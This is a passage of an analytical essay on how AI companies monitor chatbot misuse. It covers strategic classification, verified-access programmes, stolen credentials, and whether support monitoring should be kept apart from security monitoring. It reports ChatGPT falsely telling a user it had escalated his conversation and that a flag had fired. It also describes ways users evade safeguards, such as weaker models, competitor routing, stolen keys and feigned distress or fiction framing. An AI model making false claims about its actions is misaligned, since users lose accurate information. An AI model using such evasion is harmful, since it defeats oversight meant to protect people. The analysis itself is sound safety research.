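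Judging content did have some effect in another of Anthropic's cases. A researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages, hiding behind a privacy-focused email provider and rented servers in the United States. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work whatever the user's purpose, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that they helped mostly with clerical tasks. But those classifiers protect only Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also found a platform for life scientists that sent a competitor's more permissive model the prompts Claude would refuse.

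### Evidence that costs something to change

A costly signal is evidence that a person can change only by making a real sacrifice or giving up part of their aim. The standard example of why this matters is a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. Parents who hear of this can buy books that nobody will read, and the number then stops predicting how well a child will do.

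*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and can change their features before Jury applies it, but every change has a cost. Jury tries to classify people by their original features. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any changes. Since acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

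Suppose that a monitor gives users a risk score from 0 to 10 and accepts anyone who scores 4 or less. An attacker who starts at 6 must lower the score by two points to pass, and passing is worth 2 units to the attacker. If each point of reduction takes away 0.5 units of that value, the attacker still gains 1 unit by passing. If each point takes away 2 units, passing would leave the attacker 2 units worse off than staying at 6 and being rejected.

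Jury can anticipate this and set a stricter threshold. If each point costs 0.5, people will change their scores by up to four points, so a threshold of 0 keeps out everyone who starts above 4. Everyone who starts below 4 can still get in, but most of them now have to lower their scores to do so. The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes with the cost.

| Cost per point | How far people will move | Threshold that keeps out everyone who starts above 4 | What a harmless user who starts at 2 pays |
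|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 1 point | 3 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | Less than 4 points | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Less than 20 points | None, short of rejecting everyone | Not applicable |

The wording of a message belongs in the bottom row, or below it, because users can change it with almost no effort, and no threshold makes such a signal reliable. In the middle row, Jury succeeds by making harmless people work to prove themselves, as a chatbot would if it demanded a long justification from every chemistry student.

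Hardt and colleagues give every contestant the same stake in passing, but real attackers' stakes differ. If passing were worth 20 to an attacker, a price of 2 per point would not keep them out, because they would pay to cross the whole scale. Faking a signal may be too expensive for a bored teenager but a negligible expense for an intelligence service.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a company can rely on keeping its rule secret, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. A chatbot is unusually exposed to the second problem because users learn something about the rule from each answer or refusal and can try again within seconds.

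The best rule can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs like those of the books, where moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra ones. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, it is also intractable to find a rule that is only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve it. These results are about worst cases, and a company with a rough idea of its attackers' costs can still do better than one that ignores them.

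Hardt and colleagues showed this with spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware would lose the spammer a lot, because the message has no purpose without it. A classifier that accounted for these losses beat a standard one even when the estimates were quite inaccurate and spammers did little to evade it.

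Attackers who use a chatbot have to ask the question they need answered, just as a malware sender has to include the malware link. The poisoner can easily avoid mentioning the flatmate, but still has to ask about the poison. Supporters of OpenAI's method make this argument, and the imitation argument doesn't refute it. The imitation argument does imply that a monitor should give most weight to what people request and little to how they describe themselves. The cues that OpenAI's clinicians worked on are largely about how people describe themselves.

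### Verified access

A company can also ask directly for signals that are hard to fake, by making users prove who they are, as Anthropic does with applicants for Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies this by noting that a programmer or an attacker could type "find vulnerabilities in my code". In February 2026, OpenAI began offering fewer interruptions in security work to people who verified their identity. It still used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity, and it still prohibited verified users from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission.

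By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced new, higher tiers for people willing to provide more proof. Members of the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. It could, for example, look for flaws in a compiled program without the source code.

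Anthropic has published its requirements in more detail. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, with stricter entry requirements for more dangerous work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, or a business registration |
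| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Background checks, plus proof such as certifications, accreditation or past test reports |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

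A small testing firm without accreditation can still apply for Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and can show evidence of client work from the past 12 months. An honest firm already meets these requirements, but an attacker would have to spend a year building a real business or buy one, and either would take far more time or money than rewording a prompt.

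To put invented numbers on this, suppose that one applicant in 100 is an attacker. That is a much higher base rate than among ordinary users, because a less restricted model attracts people who want to misuse it. If 60% of honest applicants and 2% of attackers can produce the evidence, passing has a likelihood ratio of 2/60, or 1/30:

1/99 × 1/30 = 1/2,970

About one approved user in 3,000 would be an attacker. If stolen or borrowed credentials let 20% of attackers pass, that rises to about one in 300. The check still helps, but each attacker who passes now has access to a more dangerous model. Turning away 40% of honest applicants is also a serious drawback, though Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. Attackers can presumably reapply too, and will know a little more about the check when they do.

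Verification also makes bans more effective. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life scientists, its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. An account that requires a passport and a matching face is harder to replace. Verification can therefore discourage misuse even if it reveals nothing about intent, because the user has a verified identity to lose.

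Both companies have similar programmes for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for drug discovery and related research, at first for qualified companies in the United States. Since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply. OpenAI requires them to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments.

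Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that the company developed with the US government and opened to its first participants. Participants get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. Anthropic sends everyone else's life sciences research questions to its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable, so an unverified biologist gets a weaker answer but isn't accused of bad intent.

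### Credentials in the wrong hands

Credentials for verified access can be stolen, shared or held by the wrong people. The first serious case came within weeks of the April 2026 launch of Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group reached the model on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

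David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. If each of the 40 vetted organisations has 100 users, 4,000 people have access, and Anthropic may not have checked any of them individually. That is a reason to cap the number of users, as Anthropic does in its higher tiers.

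A more ordinary way to pass as a harmless user is to steal that user's access. Anthropic found that criminals it suspects of ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen API key (the secret code that lets software use a model) for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that trusts accounts would have attributed their requests to a legitimate business.

The companies have responded by making credentials harder to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 individual members have had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device or lose their extra access. Anthropic makes members of its cyber programme replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept static or long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. Those rules would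 make it difficult to use one stolen key for three weeks, but they don't protect against an employee misusing a genuine login.

Checking credentials does not help when a dangerous person holds a genuine one. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also infiltrated and extorted. Security researchers live on such rewards, and Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access, so this attacker's record might have counted as evidence of good character.

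In biology, the people who worry Anthropic most are often working scientists at real institutions. Anthropic doesn't allege that those in its case studies meant any harm. These scientists would pass a check of their qualifications, so a company that wanted to exclude them would have to consider who they work for and where. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists such considerations among its reasons for denying access. They include the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use, the risk that a third party compels an organisation to provide access, and whether the organisation's main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. These criteria will exclude many honest people because of their employer or country.

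Neither company treats verification as a replacement for monitoring. By default, Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Those members are hard to monitor because an authorised break-in test and a real break-in can involve the same commands in the same order. The difference is whether the system's owner, who isn't in the conversation, agreed to it.

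## The case for keeping support and security monitoring apart

A company may do harm by using one system for both support and security monitoring, because distressed users may confide less in a system that also looks for criminals. This could happen even if intent inference works on people who hide their aims and so helps catch more attackers.

### One cue with two meanings

OpenAI's self-harm training treats an expression of despair as a reason for more care. In *TRACE*, the defence that weighs an innocent and a hostile reading of a conversation, the same words can be a reason for suspicion. One of the eleven manipulation cues it looks for is "emotional-pressure", which means the user invokes distress or urgency. *TRACE* groups this cue with building rapport and claiming professional authority, which are also ways to get someone to lower their guard.

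Each interpretation is right about some people, because some pleas come from con artists who invent emergencies and others from people in real ones. *TRACE* doesn't refuse because of distress alone, and its designers also trained it on 600 sensitive but harmless conversations. But they built those conversations from harmless questions that sound dangerous, not from the messages of people in crisis, so the training gives a frightened user only limited protection.

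Suppose someone writes that an ex-partner has found their new address, that they are terrified and haven't slept, and that they want to know how people hide tracking apps on a phone. A victim needs the answer to find such an app, but a stalker who wants to install one can tell the same story.

In an invented example, 10,000 people ask this question and 100 of them are stalkers. Of the stalkers, 60% claim to be afraid, and of the other 9,900, 30% truthfully say they are. A claim of fear then has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2, as a sign of a stalker, so a security monitor would be correct to count it as evidence of bad intent. But 2,970 of the 3,030 people who mention fear, or 98%, are telling the truth. If the chatbot refuses everyone who mentions fear, it turns away 2,970 frightened people to stop 60 stalkers, each of whom can ask again without mentioning it.

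If a third of the frightened people hear about this and stop mentioning their fear, only 1,980 will still mention it, and the share of stalkers among those who mention fear will rise from 2.0% to 2.9%. The cue would seem to the security team to be getting better. The other 990 people would get an answer suited to someone who is only curious, perhaps without the warning that deleting a tracking app can alert the person who installed it.

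A merged system could separately estimate the chance that the user is in danger and the chance that the user is dangerous. The user's fear would raise both estimates. Two estimates would represent the evidence more accurately than one, but the chatbot would still have to send a single reply, and a victim needs more detail where a stalker should get less. Sometimes one reply can meet both requirements, for instance by explaining how to find a hidden app without explaining how to hide one, but many questions can't be split this way.

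Feigning despair may help an adversary avoid consequences much more than it helps them get dangerous details out of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains to withhold those details from people in crisis. The poisoner might ask about closed rooms and sleeping people, notice the chatbot's answers becoming more cautious, and say that the gas is for themselves. If the system treats this as true, the poisoner gets a sympathetic reply and a hotline number, and the case goes to a process that OpenAI designed around the user's privacy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not then referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A rule like that gives a dangerous person who is about to be caught a reason to claim to be suicidal.

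A system that assumed the claim was manipulation would avoid this problem, but it would also treat a suicidal person as a liar just when they had finally told someone.

Distress is very useful to a support system but of little use to a security system, because an adversary can easily fake it or leave it out. This supports a modest form of separation, in which a security monitor would count distress neither for nor against the user. It would judge the poisoner on the questions about closed rooms.

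### What follows a flag at OpenAI

How much people hold back presumably depends on what they think will happen to them. OpenAI described its process for violence in April 2026.

1. Automated systems look for possible breaches of the rules. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and tools that recognise known harmful files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on.
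3. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The criteria for a referral are deliberately flexible, and a user can meet them without naming a target, a means or a time. That makes it harder for a discreet attacker to stay just below the threshold, but also for someone with frightening thoughts to know what they can safely say.

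OpenAI has been adding to the ways it can respond to users without contacting the police. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is also working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

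| Response | What leads to it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Warning signs of violence in recent chats | Possibly nobody |
| A ban, which can cover the user's other accounts | A serious breach, such as using ChatGPT to plan violence | The user, who can appeal |
| An alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress in a teenager, or a deactivation over violence | The parent, who doesn't get the conversation itself |
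| A message to a trusted contact (planned as of April 2026) | Signs that an adult who chose a contact may need more support | The person the user chose |
| A police referral | An imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

Support and security monitoring already overlap for teenagers, since OpenAI can contact a parent either because a child may be suicidal or because the child has lost an account over violence. A teenager who wants to avoid one message has reason to avoid both. Yet the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, warned that the teenagers' version could give parents false confidence. If the alerts are unreliable, teenagers may stay silent for fear of them even when their parents wouldn't receive any.

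OpenAI counted 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, slightly over two a day. The company gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny noted, so outsiders cannot tell how many began with someone talking about their own distress. The number is tiny next to ChatGPT's user base, so an ordinary person in distress faces almost no risk of a referral, but people tend to hear about the policy without hearing how rarely referrals happen.

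#### Who reads the conversations

The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, published *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. It describes a tiny group of staff who have to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing material. To one of them, Sarah, the job used to feel like reading people's diaries.

A shared team would lengthen the delay unless the team grew. As an invented example, suppose reviewers can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day and 1,500 arrive. After 30 days, 15,000 are waiting, and a new one waits 15 days if the team reads them in order. If security monitoring adds another 300 a day, the backlog after 30 days is 24,000 and the wait is 24 days. An investigation into a slow cyber campaign might still work after a three-week delay, but a suicidal crisis often won't last that long. Sorting by urgency would help,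 though it relies on the same automated systems that the reviewers are meant to check.

OpenAI seems to be planning for support and security monitoring to share a review team. In a post about its privacy dispute with the New York Times, it described a future in which it encrypts users' messages so that even the company can't read them, while automated systems look for safety problems. Those systems might escalate problems such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats to one small, highly vetted team. This is good for privacy because fewer people see users' messages. But the same reviewer might then read about a user's despair and also decide whether somebody is a hacker.

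### Whether consequences make people say less

Therapists have argued about this since the 1970s. In 1969 a student in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman he knew. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. He stopped attending therapy, and two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Many other states then began to require or permit therapists to warn of such threats.

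In *Doing Their Duty*, Griffin Edwards (2014) tested whether these laws saved lives. States adopted them at different times and in different forms, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide in states that had just adopted a law with changes elsewhere. The model used fixed effects to control for lasting differences between states. Edwards estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by 5%.

Such a result may arise because patients with violent thoughts keep quiet or stay away from therapy, or because therapists avoid patients who could make them liable. State totals can't show which happened. Chatbot users may also keep quiet or stay away, and a company that fears lawsuits can have its model end conversations about violence, as OpenAI is preparing to do when someone seems fixated on it.

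Edwards's estimate of a 5% rise in homicides is surprisingly large, given that only a minority of killers have recently seen a therapist. If such people committed one homicide in ten (an invented share), their killings would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. American homicide also rose and fell steeply in the decades after the ruling, partly because of the crack cocaine trade, which reached different states at different times. Fixed effects don't remove changes that happen at different times in different states. Economists have since shown that comparing early and late adopters of a law can also mislead when the law's effect changes over time. The result is a good reason to doubt that mandatory warnings save lives overall, but a weak basis for predicting how many people would die if a chatbot company adopted them.

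In *It Is Never Okay to Talk about Suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists why they had done so. Seventy percent cited practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization. Fewer mentioned shame. People can't always say accurately why they kept quiet, and the study included only patients who had hidden their thoughts. Even so, their answers suggest that many of them weighed the consequences fairly deliberately, and that a company could influence such decisions by changing what a disclosure leads to.

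The randomised evidence comes from teenagers. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) had 562 high-school students listen to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. A promise of either kind raised the share willing to disclose sensitive matters from 39% to 46.5%. Adding exceptions to the promise lowered the share willing to come back from 72% to 62%. The effect on disclosure was modest, and more than half of the students weren't willing to disclose everything even with a promise. The trial also measured only intentions about an imaginary doctor.

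Monitoring may discourage people from confiding in software more than it discourages them from confiding in a doctor. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a person was operating it and others that it was automatic. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing, did less to manage the impression they made, and showed sadness more openly. A chatbot may appeal to someone in distress partly because no person is there, and human review takes away some of that appeal.

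No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether distressed people tell a chatbot less once they know staff may read the conversation. OpenAI could look for a drop in disclosures after August 2025, when it publicised its referrals to the police, though other changes to ChatGPT that month would make the result hard to interpret.

Whether monitoring deters users from expressing distress depends on what they believe about it, and ChatGPT has misinformed at least one of them. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined the conversations of Allan Brooks, whose delusion that the fate of the world was in his hands ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that his language of distress had automatically triggered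 a critical moderation flag. Both statements were false. Someone less determined might have concluded from the second that expressing distress gets an account flagged. Brooks, however, wanted OpenAI's staff to read the conversation, so the prospect of human review doesn't deter everyone.

### The claims of people at risk

People whom a user might hurt, such as the poisoner's flatmate, have no say in how much privacy the user gets. Their claim to protection is at least as strong as the user's claim to a confidential conversation. Separation protects the user partly at the expense of those people. Courts will have to weigh some of these claims. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

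Separate systems can also miss someone who is both distressed and dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had written to ChatGPT about suicide as well as violence, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A support system that handled only the suicidal messages might classify the attacker as someone who needed comfort, and a security system that handled only the violent messages might dismiss them as fantasy. A reviewer who read both sets could reasonably be more worried than one who read either set alone.

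The case doesn't show that separation caused the failure, though. OpenAI's systems had flagged the violent conversations in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed them and that management decided not to contact the police. 凤凰网 adds that the company gave weight to the user's privacy and judged the material to be fantasy. OpenAI banned the account, but the user returned two days later on another, which the company connected to the first only after the shooting. OpenAI says it would refer the account to the police under its current standards. So the people deciding had access to the violent messages but set the threshold too high. The ban, a typical security response, didn't remove the danger, and it might have cut a suicidal person off from support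 if it had worked.

An earlier failure is better evidence against separation. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how, in 2025, OpenAI missed the scale of disturbing conversations on ChatGPT. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The team knew how to find patterns in users' behaviour, but OpenAI had assigned it to look for adversaries, and it didn't notice the users whose mental health was deteriorating.

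#### The prosecutors' appeal

A group of American prosecutors wants companies to bring the two kinds of monitoring closer together. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) covers letters that Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December. The 21 signatories, including all five New York City district attorneys, asked the companies to make chatbots withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun, and to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms. They also asked the companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

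Their most relevant proposal is a "crisis protocol" that a chatbot would switch to when someone expresses an interest in firearms and shows either violent or suicidal intent. The user couldn't undo it by reframing the conversation or calling it a role play. Because both kinds of intent lead to the same restrictions, this would deal with the poisoner who claims to be suicidal, at least if the poisoner had asked about guns. It would also stop an adaptive attacker from simply trying a new cover story.

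The protocol burdens people who tell the truth. A hunter who admits to a bad night and mentions suicide would enter it, and nothing they said afterward would get them out of it. Since guns are so lethal, a few weeks of overcautious answers may well be justified. But a hunter who knew about the protocol could easily avoid it by saying nothing about the bad night.

The prosecutors would keep some separation at the end of the process by sending serious threats either to the police or to mental health crisis teams. How much people hold back may depend on how reliably companies choose between the two. The group complains that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. Edwards linked mandatory warnings to more homicides, so the prosecutors might do better to press for good judgment than for an automatic rule.

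#### How far separation could go

The counterargument based on people at risk is much stronger for violence than for the fields OpenAI mentioned in May 2026. The same person can have suicidal and violent intentions, and it would be hard to defend a rule that hid one from the people assessing the other. Despair is much weaker evidence of whether someone who asks for a vulnerability scan is authorised to run it. Computer criminals mostly want money or secrets, and their emotional state is poor evidence of either motive.

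Biology has at least one exception. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American army microbiologist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had a long history of psychiatric treatment, and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A monitor that ignored distress in every biology conversation would discard relevant information about someone like him. If it treated distress as suspicious, though, most of the people it flagged would be unhappy graduate students with no intent to cause harm.

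A company could keep notes about a user's distress within the support system, where they would not affect what the user can do in biology or computer security unless a reviewer found a credible threat to someone's life. Information could move more freely from security to support, so that an investigator who came across a suicidal hacker could make sure the chatbot offered help. This arrangement would barely weaken the company's defenses against competent attackers.

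Users would still have to believe the promise. A company could make it more credible by using separate reviewers and by publishing how often it invoked the exception. OpenAI could publish similar figures in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to release in early 2027.

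## Whether distressed people disclose and dangerous people conceal

Many suicidal people deny being suicidal when asked, and nearly half of American mass shooters told somebody beforehand that they meant to do harm. The dispute so far has assumed that distressed people show what they intend and dangerous people hide it, but these facts cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Patients who said they were fine

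Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or just after discharge. Staff wrote the notes before they knew the outcome, so hindsight couldn't affect what they recorded. The charts of 50 patients included their last statement about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 had denied having any. Twenty-one of the 76 had a current agreement with staff not to harm themselves.

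Some of the denials may have been true when the patients made them. Suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, and many of these patients seemed better briefly before getting worse again. The charts can't distinguish patients who lied from those whose suicidal thoughts returned soon afterward.

Busch and colleagues also had no comparison group. Patients who survive deny suicidal thoughts too, perhaps just as often, so the 78% shows that a denial is poor reassurance but not that it is a warning sign. They cite an earlier study that followed 954 patients, 25 of whom died by suicide. Those 25 had expressed suicidal thoughts less often than the other patients. With so few deaths, the difference could be chance, but one would expect the opposite if talking about suicide were a dependable sign of short-term danger.

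The patients' distress showed in other ways. In their last week, 79% had severe or extreme anxiety or agitation. In one day's notes, one patient denied suicidal thoughts three times and promised not to self-harm, while pacing, wringing their hands and telling staff they were afraid of their own impulses. The patient died minutes after staff last checked. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman examined the last 30 days of 157 patients who died by suicide, including some who had denied suicidal thoughts and some who had admitted them. Most of these patients also had recorded anxiety or agitation.

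People can control how they answer a question about suicide more easily than they can control their agitation, so agitation might still show when someone is hiding their intent. But many psychiatric inpatients are agitated. If 40% of the patients who survive are this agitated (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is 79/40, or about 2. A chatbot also can't see a user pacing. It might detect messages sent at four in the morning or the same worry repeated in different words, but none of these studies tested whether such written signs work as well as a nurse's observation.

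People can succeed in denying a suicide attempt even when there is physical evidence. Psychiatric News (2018) reported on 128 people who survived self-inflicted gunshot wounds, 29% of whom denied attempting suicide. Some of these injuries were presumably accidents, but psychiatric consultants found the circumstances suspicious in 16 cases, about 40% of the denials. Patients who denied an attempt were far more likely than the others to go home instead of into inpatient care.

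### How little silence proves

In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) used comparison groups. They pooled 71 studies covering 4,669,303 people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide, and measured how well expressing suicidal thoughts predicted those deaths.

Of the people who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed (the sensitivity). Of the people who didn't die by suicide, 86% had expressed none (the specificity). Of the people who had expressed suicidal thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years (the positive predictive value).

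These figures allow a rough calculation of likelihood ratios. If someone expresses suicidal thoughts, their odds of dying by suicide are multiplied by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. If they don't, their odds are multiplied by the share of suicide deaths that the cue missed divided by the specificity.

| Where the studies took place | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value | Odds multiplied by, if thoughts expressed | Odds multiplied by, if not |
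|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.7% | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| Among psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Elsewhere, such as primary care, prisons and the army | 22% | 96% | 0.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |

ChatGPT's users are more like the people in the bottom row than like psychiatric patients. In that row, expressing suicidal thoughts is a fairly informative sign of suicide risk, but not expressing them lowers the odds of suicide by only about a fifth. A company that treated users who expressed no suicidal thoughts as safe would miss 78% of the people who later died by suicide.

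McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many of those 78% had no suicidal thoughts yet when they were asked, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate of concealment. Most of the studies asked people only once, at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years. A chatbot that someone talks to every week has an advantage over a single questionnaire because it may still be in use when the thoughts begin. This supports OpenAI's attention to trajectories, whether or not people hide their intent.

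Sensitivity also varied widely across the studies, from 0 to 97%. In studies where more people expressed suicidal thoughts, this cue identified more of those who died by suicide but also raised more false alarms. Closer questioning may have the same effect. More specific statements seem to be better evidence of risk. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans or threats, these were associated with 8.5 times the odds of suicide, compared with 3.2 times for suicidal thoughts of an unspecified kind.

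### Who tells, and whom they tell

A better measure of concealment comes from people known to have had suicidal thoughts. In *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues pooled 94 studies of just over a million people who had thought about suicide, planned it or attempted it, including some who had died. Only 45.9% had told another person. The rate was lower among people who died by suicide than in samples from the general community. In *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, Hallford reports that 38% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month had told someone. The article also reports that nearly 60% of those who died had left no documented disclosure.

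Rates vary widely around these averages, and the researchers estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found a disclosure rate of 75.6% among 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) found a rate of 75% for suicidal thoughts among 100 adolescents in hospital, but teenagers often end up in hospital because somebody has found out. Surveys of living people probably overstate disclosure, because a person who hides suicidal thoughts from everyone may well hide them from the researcher too.

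So a large minority of suicidal people, and quite possibly a majority, tell nobody. But none of these studies measured what people tell a chatbot, which could be different. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Similarly, Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was more common when people reported it in writing online than when they reported it verbally.

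One person's story can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that the clinical rates don't reliably indicate how many distressed users hide their distress from software. The true share might be lower, as long as people expect the software to keep what they tell it private.

#### What OpenAI can count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate of either figure.

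The first figure, by definition, leaves out anyone who gives only indirect signs. If the 1.2 million were the 45.9% who disclose, there would be about 1.4 million more who don't. This estimate is very rough because Hallford and colleagues counted people who had ever told another person, while OpenAI counted what users typed in one week. But it gives some idea of how many people a count of explicit signs could miss.

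The count also depends on the threshold OpenAI chose. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. Detection can also miss users who speak plainly, so a missed case doesn't always mean the user concealed something. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was.

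#### A teenager's cover story

Some distressed users disclose and conceal in the same conversation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts over several months, and that when it wouldn't answer certain questions, he presented them as research for a story. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him this idea by telling him it could discuss suicide for fiction. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

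OpenAI denied causing his death in its answer to the court. It said he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The two accounts conflict over who was responsible, but both describe a user who got past a refusal. If the allegations are right, he said what was wrong before he began disguising his requests, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's fictional teenagers did. In that case, a monitor with access to his earlier messages could have detected the risk by giving them more weight than the cover story, even if it couldn't tell that the story was false.

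### Attackers who tell someone

Threat assessors use the word "leakage" when someone tells a third party that they intend to commit violence before doing so. The FBI's main study of leakage, *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), examined 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, relying almost entirely on police investigation files. On average, each shooter had shown four or five concerning behaviours that people around them could observe. According to ASIS's *Portrait of a Shooter*, a summary for security professionals, 56% of the shooters had leaked their intent. Signs related to mental health were slightly more common, at 62%.

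In 54% of cases, at least one person who noticed such behaviour did nothing, and in 41% somebody reported it to the police. Silver and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives struggle to see the behaviour as dangerous and worry about wrongly labelling someone they know. A chatbot company is less influenced by personal loyalty, but it also knows the person far less well.

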